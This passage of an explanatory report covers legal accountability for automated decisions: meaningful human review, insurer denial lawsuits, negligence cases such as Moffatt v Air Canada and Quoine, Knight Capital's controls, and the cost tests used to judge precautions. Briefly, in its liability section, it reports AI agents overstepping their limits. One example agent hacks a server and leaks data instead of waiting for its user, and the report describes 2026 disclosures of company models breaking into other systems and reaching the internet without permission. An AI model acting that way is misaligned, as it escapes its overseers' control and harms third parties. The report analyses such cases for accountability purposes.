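These tests overlap enough that a deployer can prepare for all of them together. They depend on whether the reviewer had the authority to change the outcome, was competent to judge it, had access to the underlying facts, and was involved before the decision took effect. None of them sets a minimum review time, but the reviewer needs enough time for these factors to matter. She cannot weigh a delivery record, for example, if she had no time to open it.

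| Factor | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the outcome | Reversals that the organisation carried out | Targets for agreeing with the system; a manager must approve every reversal |
| Competence | Training records; results on planted errors | Training that covers only how to use the screen |
| Access to the facts | A stored copy of what her screen showed; a log of the documents she opened | She saw only a summary written by the system |
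| Enough time | Time spent on each case; number of cases per shift | Dozens of approvals within a few seconds |
| Involvement before the decision takes effect | The approval is earlier than the payment or refusal | The customer received the refusal first |

A written policy is weaker evidence than any of these records. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey of organisations that use AI in which 84% said they check its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. But the ICO also spoke to more than 30 employers about their recruitment tools. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, many described the tools as supporting human decisions when often no person was meaningfully involved. The employers may have believed this description, since someone in the recruitment team did see the results.

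Averages can mislead too. A refund reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of 80 cases and 32 minutes on each of the other ten would average the expected four minutes. An investigator should therefore look at the time spent on the disputed case and at how the times vary. A long time is weaker evidence than a short one, because a case can be open on the screen without anyone reading it.

The log should show what the reviewer saw as well as what she clicked. If the first Anna Novak disputed her case, the entry "reviewed and confirmed, 4 min 10 s" would make the review look sound even if the screen had shown only the other customer's file. In that case, the reviewer would have had time, training and authority, but could not have noticed that the message was about a kettle.

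A retailer that wants to defend its reviews can also ask reviewers for a short reason in each case. If the reviewer herself writes "Carrier confirms delivery, signed by customer", that shows someone opened the delivery record. A reason that the agent drafts and the reviewer accepts is very little evidence that anyone did.

### Why few changed decisions prove little

People who suspect a rubber stamp often ask how many decisions the reviewers changed. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, c the catch rate, and f the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse. The share of decisions they change is

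$$o = e \times c + (1 - e) \times f$$

Suppose the agent refuses 200 requests a day. The following reviewers are invented.

| Reviewer | Wrong refusals | Share she catches | Correct refusals she reverses | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a poor agent | 5% | 60% | 0% | 3% |
| Reverses 3% of cases at random | 5% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Excellent, with a good agent | 1% | 90% | 0% | 0.9% |

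A low rate of changed decisions can come from a careful reviewer or from one who doesn't read the cases. To interpret the rate, an investigator needs an independent estimate of how often the agent is wrong. One way is to have experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the earlier result.

A record with no changes at all can be more informative. If 5% of refusals were wrong and the reviewer caught 60% of those, the chance that she would change nothing in a day of 200 cases is $0.97^{200}$, or about 0.2%, so a reviewer who changed nothing all day was almost certainly catching less than 60%. But if only 1% of refusals were wrong, she would change nothing on about 30% of days, and the investigator would need several weeks of records.

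### Cigna's one-second reviews

Two American lawsuits show how these factors work when the two sides disagree about the facts. Neither depends on the European or Californian tests, so applying the factors to them shows only how strong the evidence of human involvement is.

The health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check claims against the treatments it considered acceptable for each diagnosis. The plaintiffs allege that Cigna's doctors then denied claims in batches, at about one a second, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported from internal documents that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials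 would have taken about 100 hours, compared with 20,000 hours at four minutes each.

If those figures are right, the doctors had formal authority and medical competence, but no time to look at a patient's records. A signature given in 1.2 seconds would almost certainly fail the ICO's criteria.

Cigna said in 2023 that PxDx was a simple sorting tool for common, inexpensive procedures and did not use AI. This defence has some merit, because people had decided in advance which treatments to accept for which diagnoses. Under the ICO's draft, some systems of that kind would count as applying a human decision. But a rule made in advance is not evidence that a doctor considered a particular patient. If the insurance plan promised such a review, Cigna would still have to show that it took place.

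The case has not reached a verdict. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million members. A ruling on that request would settle whether the members can sue together, but not whether Cigna broke the law.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

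The case against UnitedHealth is harder to judge because the company says doctors made every decision. Its nH Predict tool compares a patient with about six million others and predicts how many days of care she will need after leaving hospital. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, UnitedHealthcare stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days because of the algorithm, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

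UnitedHealthcare says that only medical directors decide on coverage, using the criteria of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff and families plan care. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) reports that a federal judge ruled in February 2025 that federal law barred most of the plaintiffs' claims. He let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith that contracts imply. The order did not find that the tool made the decisions or that the denials were wrong. A later account of the case in HEALTH CARE un-covered says that the insurers UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana were all still defending such suits.

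The most useful evidence about whether staff had the authority to overrule the tool is a reported internal target. In 2023, naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, aimed to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to the average across many patients, an employee who extended one stay would have had to shorten others. Either way, employees who were formally allowed to disagree with the tool had a strong reason not to.

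If the target bound only the staff who prepared the cases, the medical directors may have remained free to decide. The plaintiffs would then need to show that a director relied on what those staff gave her. Her records could settle much of this by showing whether she opened the treating doctor's notes, how long she spent on them and how often she approved a stay longer than the prediction. Under the EU's SCHUFA judgment, a court could also ask whether she drew so strongly on the prediction that it counted as the decision itself.

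The best-known figure in the case is much weaker evidence. The complaint alleges that about 90% of the denials were overturned when patients appealed, and people often quote this as the tool's error rate. But it also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For every 100,000 denials, that means about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody tested the other 99,800 denials, so the figures are compatible with an error rate anywhere from nearly zero to nearly 100%. Some reversals may also have rested on documents that the insurer first saw during the appeal.

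Broader figures from the same newsletter narrow the range a little. In 2023, private Medicare insurers denied 3.2 million requests to approve care. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals, so insurers reversed roughly a tenth of the denials. That is a high minimum error rate for any review process, but the figure includes decisions made without algorithms.

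Federal investigators also found that insurers reversed about 95% of appealed denials of stays in skilled nursing homes, and 97% where naviHealth had processed the request. The small difference gives little reason to blame the tool in particular. The problem may lie in how insurers decide on nursing care generally.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what these policies require. He argues that the policies also do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe enough to use and shift blame to the employee at the end of the process, away from the agency that chose the system and the company that sold it.

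Suppose a clerk had checked every debt notice in Australia's Robodebt scheme before it went out, and had the authority and time to correct it. If her instructions had told her to compare reported income with the averaged tax figures, she would have repeatedly confirmed an unlawful calculation. The government could then have truthfully told each recipient that a person had reviewed the debt.

The best reply is that people's ability to oversee a system varies, and a deployer can measure and improve it. In one of the trials described earlier, for example, a warning from a separate system helped physicians. A reviewer can also do work that does not depend on spotting rare errors, such as listening to a driver's explanation of a trip before closing his account. And if legislators dropped the requirement, many organisations would keep the algorithm and remove the person. The Amsterdam judges could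 reject Uber's review as symbolic only because the law required genuine human involvement.

This reply works only if the rules test how well reviewers catch errors, and mostly they don't. The ICO's criteria and the Californian definition cover the reviewer's training, her authority and the information she considers. A reviewer could meet all these requirements and still miss nine errors in ten. Judges and regulators can partly fix this by asking deployers for measurements of the share of errors their reviewers catch, as well as training certificates.

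Green's own remedy goes further by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before it starts using the algorithm. That is a lot to require for a retailer's refunds, but much easier to defend for welfare debts or hospital care, where a wrong decision can do serious harm before anyone hears an appeal.

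## Judge who is liable when an unsupervised system does harm

Careful human review does not determine who pays when an automated decision does harm. If the law or the terms of sale entitle Anna Novak to a €150 refund for her broken kettle, the retailer still owes her that money after paying the wrong customer. She doesn't have to show that anyone was careless, because her claim rests on the sale.

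Carelessness matters when the loss goes beyond the sale or falls on someone who never bought anything. If the agent wrongly marks a shopper as a fraudster and the retailer tells other shops, which then close her accounts, she might sue for negligence in Canada, Singapore or the United States. Courts in continental Europe ask similar questions about fault and causation under their own codes.

### The questions a court asks

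In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, what a reasonable operator would have done, whether this kind of harm was foreseeable, and whether the defendant's failure caused the loss. A contract between the two may change the outcome.

Agents make each of these questions harder, as the chief technology officer of GovTech Singapore explains in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*. He draws on a May 2026 discussion paper by lawyers and technologists whom Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority brought together. In one example, a user tells her assistant agent to sign her up at midnight for a class. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's personal information in the process. According to its reasoning record, it would normally have asked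 her first, but she was asleep and the class might fill up.

A duty of care usually requires some closeness between the parties, such as that between a retailer and its customer. The company that built the assistant's model had never heard of the cloud provider whose server the agent entered. Courts have extended the duty to strangers, but rarely across a chain of five companies' systems.

It is also hard to say what a reasonable operator would have done, because common practice changes so fast. Most agent products in Wang, Li and Tian's April survey asked for approval during a run, but by August Claude Code no longer did so by default for most actions. A court should judge the retailer by what was reasonable when it acted, so the retailer needs a dated record of why it placed its checkpoints where it did. (What a precaution would have cost matters too.)

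Harm is foreseeable if the defendant could have expected that general kind of harm, even if not how it came about. A bank can foresee that a trading agent may lose money without predicting the glitch that causes the loss. The retailer can foresee payments to the wrong person, since customers share names. A cyberattack that begins with a request to book a class is much harder to foresee, and every extra tool or system adds ways for a harmless instruction to cause harm.

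A contract can settle who pays among the companies that signed it. The people whose information leaked from the server signed nothing.

### Whether the missing check would have helped

To prove causation in a civil case, the claimant normally has to show that care by the defendant would more likely than not have prevented the loss. With an automated workflow, this can depend on how often checks would have caught the kind of error that caused the loss.

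Suppose a customer complains that nobody at a retailer reviewed her case. If the retailer's reviewers catch 60% of errors like hers, a review would probably have prevented her loss. If they catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's paid testers did with dangerous commands, it probably wouldn't have, and her claim could fail. Retailers would then have a stronger defence if their reviewers were worse at catching errors. A court can avoid this result by asking what a competent reviewer with a proper screen and enough time would have caught.

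The problem gets worse when several companies each leave something out. Say the retailer omitted a check that would have caught 40% of such errors, and the provider omitted a different one with the same catch rate. Neither check alone would probably have saved the customer. If the two work independently, however, both together would have caught

$$1 - 0.6 \times 0.6 = 64\%$$

of the errors. She would probably have been safe if both companies had done their part, but she can't prove that either company's failure made the difference. Some courts relax the test when several defendants contributed to a loss, but a claimant can't count on it.

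She also needs evidence. The Business Times article points out that tracing the cause may require training data, system logs and proprietary code that an ordinary consumer will never see, and that sometimes nobody can identify the cause.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and applied for the reduced fare within a week, but could not get it. In February, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

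*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, treated a chatbot's false statement as negligent misrepresentation, which is a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer, and the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to trust the chatbot less than the rest of the website.

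Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but never explained why. The tribunal said this amounted to suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, though people often attribute those words to the airline.

The airline lost partly because it gave no information about what kind of system the chatbot was and relied on contract terms it didn't produce. The case is therefore little guide to how a deployer with test results and measured error rates would fare. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but a customer whom an agent refuses inside a closed workflow has no comparable evidence unless she can get the log.

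Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. (The tribunal made two C$10 slips in adding up the fares, both in the airline's favour. Its own figures come to C$670.88.)

The decision does not bind any court. Hedley's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), a message to a mailing list of lawyers, calls it "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Business Law Today still calls it a useful reminder that companies are responsible for their AI tools. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. That seems right, because it is hard to see why a company should be responsible for a false statement on a web page but not for the same statement in a chat window.

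### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Moffatt's case concerned a statement to a person, whereas in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020, programs made contracts with each other and nobody knew until the next day.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the orders that kept it liquid. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed those orders. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade Ethereum for bitcoin, so the list of open orders shrank over six days.

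On 19 April, with few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their loans of Ethereum. It automatically bought Ethereum for them at the best price available, which came from a trading firm called B2C2. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per Ethereum for when there were too few orders to calculate one. The market rate was about 0.04. In thirteen trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for Ethereum worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

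Quoine lost the contract claim because its terms made a filled order "irreversible". A risk notice on its website mentioned cancelling trades at an "aberrant value", but this did not give it the right to cancel them. A deployer that plans to reverse its agent's mistakes should therefore make sure that both its terms and its software allow it.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void for mistake. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. Since no person knew about these contracts when the programs made them, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. It decided to consider what the programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the program until the contracts were made. It then asked whether he had set the price knowing that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and intending to profit from that. The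 court accepted that he had mainly wanted to keep his program running and to protect his firm if something unexpected happened.

The majority also held that the customers had been mistaken about how reliably the exchange would work, not about the terms of their trades.

One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, and Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the morning after the trades about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a final check of the results. Mance's approach gives the fairer outcome when an error is obvious and nobody else has relied on the trade. Under the majority's rule, traders can be more certain that a completed trade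 will stand.

The judgment, from Singapore's highest court, binds the lower courts there, and courts elsewhere may follow it if they find it persuasive. It covers deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. An agent built on a language model may give different outputs for the same input, and the provider's developers never considered the retailer's refunds. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose state of mind should count in that case.

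The judgment offers a partial answer, because what "the person running the algorithm" learns before the contract is made also counts. If an employee sees an agent accepting absurd prices and lets it continue, her knowledge could therefore count as her employer's. The court also treats shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge, so refusing to look is not a safe alternative.

The same judgment is relevant to the money that went to the wrong Anna Novak. A person may have to return a benefit if she received it at someone else's expense and it would be unjust for her to keep it. A valid contract defeats such a claim, as it defeated Quoine's. The wrong Anna Novak has no contract that entitles her to €150 for a coat she kept, so the retailer would have a good case against her under Singapore law.

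### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure back seven years. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the router's servers. In 2005, staff moved the part that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.

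In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with that switch on, the eighth server ran Power Peg and kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a large position building up on a monitoring screen that did not show the limits. While trying to fix the problem, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

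The SEC identified a series of missing controls. The refund equivalents in the table are invented.

| Missing control | What happened at Knight | Refund equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Second person checks an installation | Nobody saw that one server lacked the new code | Someone confirms that every copy of the agent has the new refund rule |
| Retest after a change | Power Peg could no longer tell when an order was complete | Past cases run again after each change to the agent |
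| Compare output with input | 212 orders led to millions of trades | Software compares payments with requests |
| Limit that stops the system | An account with a $2 million limit kept growing | A daily cap suspends payments |
| Route for warnings | Nobody acted on 97 emails | A named person receives the bank's rejection notices |
| Instructions for an emergency | Staff attempted repairs while orders kept going out | Staff suspend payments first and diagnose later |

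A 2010 rule requires brokers with direct market access to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. The SEC found that Knight had violated it since July 2011, more than a year before the loss. Unlike a private claimant, the SEC did not have to prove that a missing control had caused damage, because the lack of adequate controls was itself the violation. It did write, though, that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event.

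Knight had reviewed its controls, but mostly by listing them and confirming that they worked. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether others could send faulty orders. A retailer would make the same mistake if it corrected the outdated refund rule without checking whether other rules were out of date.

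Knight's $12 million penalty was the first under this rule, according to an SEC press release (SEC, 2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order binds nobody else, and the rule does not apply to retailers. Knight's router was conventional software that followed its code. Still, a claimant's lawyer could use the SEC's list to argue what a reasonable operator of a fast automated system would have in place, and the items on it require no special knowledge of AI.

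### Foreseeability after the incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. According to The Indian Express, civil claims over such incidents would probably rest on negligence, and it becomes easier to argue that the incidents are foreseeable as they become more frequent. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by an outside testing company, which shows that a claimant can have several possible defendants.

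The disclosures count most against the companies that made them. OpenAI's staff, for example, knew by late May that agents had reached the internet when they were not allowed to. For deployers, the effect depends on what an agent can do. A business that now gives an agent passwords and open internet access can hardly claim that nobody expected the agent to get around a barrier. That reasoning does not apply to accidents that happened before the disclosures, because courts should not judge a defendant by later news. It also does not apply to a refund agent that can only look up orders and send payments. The disclosures make no difference to liability for paying the wrong customer, since that error was already foreseeable.

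Computer-crime laws fit these cases less well. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. It allows a civil claim for losses of at least $5,000, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains. But a company may not have known that its agent was breaking into anything, and law firms cited by The Indian Express say no court has decided how to establish intent when a program causes the intrusion.

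Two lawsuits against OpenAI may test some of these liability questions. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued under California's computer-access and unfair-competition laws. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI is contesting the nonprofit's suit and cites its published technical report and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

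California's Assembly Bill 316 bars defendants that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology itself. They can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility, so the law leaves hard questions about causation open.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first appeals court ruling on AI agents under the CFAA came on 4 August 2026. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser called Comet, whose agent, the Assistant, can shop in a user's Amazon account on request. Amazon alleged that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. Amazon also alleged that the tool did not stop after several cease-and-desist notices (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

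In March, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop its AI agent from accessing Amazon's website. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), she found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation even if the user had given permission. The order never took effect because Perplexity appealed.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set the order aside. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) summarises the court's reasoning that, on these facts, the user, not the AI tool, accesses the website. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th circuit reverses injunction* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The court concluded that the Assistant could not operate wholly independently, because it relied on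 both the user and Perplexity.

The ruling favored a provider but may be worse for deployers. If it is the user who accesses a site, a business becomes a more natural defendant when its employee sends an agent to a site the agent is not allowed to access. The court did not decide whether such a business would be liable. It found only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on its CFAA claim, and it sent the case back for further proceedings, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026).

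Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026) also notes that the judges stressed the limits of their holding. They considered an agent following a user's request. No user had sent OpenAI's agents to Hugging Face, so the ruling does not settle who, if anyone, accessed Hugging Face's systems in the legal sense.

### A Senate bill and the small print

Two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close the gap over intent. As Dickinson Wright describes it, companies that build agents and businesses that run them could face civil and criminal liability when those agents hack something. The bill was still a proposal in early November. Even if Congress passes it, a bill about hacking would not help a customer whose refund an agent wrongly refuses.

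Meanwhile, one of the largest providers has moved the other way. Its updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, Dickinson Wright reports. If the retailer accepted such terms, it would probably bear the cost of a wrong payment even if the provider caused the error by changing the model overnight. The terms would not stop the first Anna Novak from suing the retailer. Nor would they stop an outsider from suing the provider, since she never agreed to them.

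American law already makes it hard for deployers to blame the software. Dickinson Wright notes that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Under a uniform act that nearly every state has adopted, software can also bind a business to a contract that no person reviewed.

Providers can also face liability claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court let product-liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead. In *Mobley v. Workday*, another court allowed a job applicant to argue that a vendor of hiring software was liable for discrimination as the employer's agent. Neither court has ruled that the company was liable.

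Lawmakers could avoid many of these disputes through strict liability, which makes certain parties pay whether or not they were careless. The Business Times article objects that a company that tested its agent thoroughly would then be as liable as one that released a half-finished agent, so companies would lose their incentive to test.

Strict liability still gives companies a reason to be careful, because a company that pays for every harm saves money by causing fewer. If the retailer had to pay €150 to each of ten wrongly refused customers a day, testing that halved those errors would save it €750 a day. The incentive is weaker if an insurer covers the harm and charges careful and careless companies the same premium. Strict liability does take away a careful company's defence when harm happens anyway, and whether that is fair depends on whether the company or the injured person can better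 bear the loss.

### Blame inside the organisation

An organisation that has to pay for a mistake must still decide who within it should answer for it. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders this question. Entrepreneur reports that about a quarter blamed the employee using the AI, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. About 10% blamed the vendor, and roughly as many were unsure.

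These opinions about who should be held responsible don't change the law, under which an employer normally has to compensate outsiders harmed by its employees' careless work. The disagreement matters more before anything goes wrong, because if the employee expects the risk team to notice a fault and the risk team expects her manager to, all three may fail to act. The retailer can prevent this by naming one person who has to act on each kind of warning.

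After an accident, people tend to blame whoever was closest to it. Passi and Singh warn that supervisors of agents can become "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a supervisor can take the blame for a failure they could not have prevented, which protects the organisations that designed and deployed the system.

The retailer could easily create such a position. At the error and catch rates assumed earlier, a reviewer who checks 90 requests a day misses about one wrong payment every three days. In a working year of 220 days, she signs off on about 80 of them. Any one of them looks like negligence to somebody who sees only that file, because the kettle and the coat are obvious in hindsight.

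When a technician at Knight missed a server, the SEC rightly brought its case against the company and criticised the lack of a second check and a written procedure. Amazon focused more on the individual when it attributed its December 2025 outage to "user error".

Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share the responsibility, because a reviewer cannot produce a readable record of the agent's work herself or grant herself the authority to act on it.

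### When a reviewer should answer for her approval

There is also a serious case for holding individual reviewers responsible. A fine on the company affects a reviewer little, if at all. If her approval has no consequences for her, she has less reason to open the delivery record on a busy afternoon. She may also be the only person who sees both the customer's message and the order, in which case nobody else can compare them.

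Personal responsibility can protect the doctor too. If she risks her licence by signing a denial she has not read, she has a strong reason to refuse a quota of one signature a second, and her employer must take that reason seriously. She would have weaker grounds to refuse if only the company were answerable. People who knew what they were doing can also use "the system failed" as an excuse.

These arguments support holding her responsible for how she reviews, but not for every error she misses. A reviewer who had four minutes per case and approved fifty refusals with one click made a choice, and disciplining her would be fair even if all fifty were correct. But a reviewer who compared the documents and overlooked one mismatch did what most reviewers do several times a month. Punishing her would not make her more attentive, and it would teach her colleagues to hide their mistakes, which the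 retailer needs to know about.

The same standard should apply to managers. The rule that Knight violated requires the chief executive to certify the company's controls every year. After Knight's staff had spent months correcting an incomplete list of those controls, its chief executive signed a certificate that referred only to "processes" to comply with the rule. A manager who sets a target of 180 checks a day, or who turns off an alert because it is annoying, has more influence over the number of missed errors than any reviewer. If the retailer disciplines the reviewer for a one-click approval, it should also find out who gave her a button that approves fifty cases at once.

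## Decide which further controls an organisation can reasonably be asked to adopt

After an accident, somebody can always name one more control that would have helped. If the retailer checks 40 finished cases a day, a customer's lawyer can ask why it did not check 80. Most of these demands have some merit, but an organisation that met them all could easily spend more on supervising its agent than the agent saves. Judges and regulators faced the same problem with ships and mines long before AI agents.

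### The Hand formula

The best-known American test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant who should have been on board had been away for 21 hours. To decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame, Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Someone who omits a precaution is negligent if

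$$B < P \times L$$

Hand put no figures into the formula. He reasoned that barges could easily come loose in a harbour crowded with wartime traffic, so it was fair to expect an attendant on board during the working day.

In the Hand formula, P × L should include only the harm the precaution would have prevented, since an attendant cannot stop every accident. The earlier calculation for approval checkpoints, p × L × c > k, is a version of this formula in which c is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Negligence law, however, counts harm to other people, such as a customer the agent wrongly refuses.

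American judges use the formula mainly to explain their reasoning. They normally tell juries only to ask what a reasonable person would have done. Many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the formula matters most when someone is hurt or property is damaged.

Critics object that nobody knows the numbers the formula requires, and Hand himself conceded in a later case that people can seldom measure them. They also object that it treats money saved by one party and an injury to another as interchangeable. Under the formula, a company may knowingly leave a danger in place if removing it costs €1 more than the expected injuries. If lawyers measure L by lost earnings, people who earn little also get less protection. The best defence is that any rule that allows risky activities must take cost into account, and the formula at least does so where others can challenge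 it.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law requires more. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the side of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner. The Board had to keep the road secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal held that cost excuses an employer only if it is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board lost because it had not shown that securing the road would have cost that much.

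The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers in Great Britain to protect the health and safety of staff and the public so far as is "reasonably practicable". An employer facing prosecution has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The standard does not cover financial loss, so it would apply to an agent that directs forklift trucks in the retailer's warehouse but not to one that pays refunds.

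No statute specifies how large a "gross" disproportion is. In the 1980s, the safety regulator suggested to an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that an operator should spend up to three times the value of the harm prevented for risks to workers, and up to ten times for high risks to the public.

The standard has been criticised as both too lenient and too strict. The European Commission argued before the EU Court of Justice that employers should not be able to use cost as a defence in this way, but lost in 2007. Economists object that spending €3 to prevent €1 of harm takes money that could prevent more harm elsewhere. One practical reason for the margin is that the employer usually produces the estimates, and an employer that wants to avoid an expense can easily produce a low estimate of the harm.

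### Two controls for the refund agent

Suppose six hidden faults occur each year, and each makes the agent pay wrongly on 0.5% of refunds, or ten a day at €150 each. With its present 40 checks a day, the retailer finds such a fault after 8.8 days on average. It could double the checks or buy software that compares each day's payments with the current refund rules. Assume the software costs €15,000 a year and finds each fault within a day.

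| | 40 extra checks a day | Daily comparison with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | €38,900 | €15,000 |
| Average time until the retailer finds a fault | 4.7 days | 1 day |
| Loss prevented per fault | €6,200 | €11,700 |
| Loss prevented per year | €37,400 | €70,500 |
| Cost per €1 of loss prevented | €1.04 | €0.21 |

The extra checks cost slightly more than they save, so the Hand formula does not require them. The software passes easily. (No court would order the retailer to protect its own money, but the arithmetic would be the same if the faults cost customers €150 each time.)

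If the faults injured people instead, and a court valued the injuries at the same amount, the British standard would require the extra checks too, because their cost exceeds the benefit by only 4%, which is far from grossly disproportionate.

The result also depends on which control comes first. Once the software finds every fault within a day, another 40 checks would prevent almost none of this loss and would still cost €38,900, so even the British standard would probably not require them. A claimant's expert who tests each missing control separately against the same losses will therefore demand too many controls.

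A cheaper alternative can also change the result. The four-minute manual comparison described earlier costs about €970 a year and would find an outdated rule as quickly as the €15,000 software. It would miss a current rule that the agent applies wrongly, because the reviewer checks only the stored rules, not the payments. If all six faults were outdated rules, the software would add almost nothing to the manual check.

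### How much depends on the number of faults

The assumption of six faults a year matters more than anything else in this comparison.

| Faults per year | Loss prevented by the extra checks (cost €38,900) | Loss prevented by the software (cost €15,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €6,200 | €11,700 |
| 2 | €12,500 | €23,500 |
| 6 | €37,400 | €70,500 |
| 7 | €43,600 | €82,200 |
| 13 | €80,900 | €152,700 |

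Under the Hand formula, an employer would have to make the extra checks if there were seven faults a year instead of six. For bodily injury, an employer willing to spend three times the value of the harm to prevent it would have to make them at just over two faults a year.

One year of records is not enough to tell whether the true average is six or seven faults a year. If the retailer found six faults last year and they occur independently, the average could be anywhere from about two to 13 a year (a 95% interval). The software saves more than it costs anywhere in that range, so nobody needs a better estimate to justify buying it. The extra checks would clearly lose money at the low end of the range and clearly save money at the high end, so each side in a dispute could honestly present figures that support its case.

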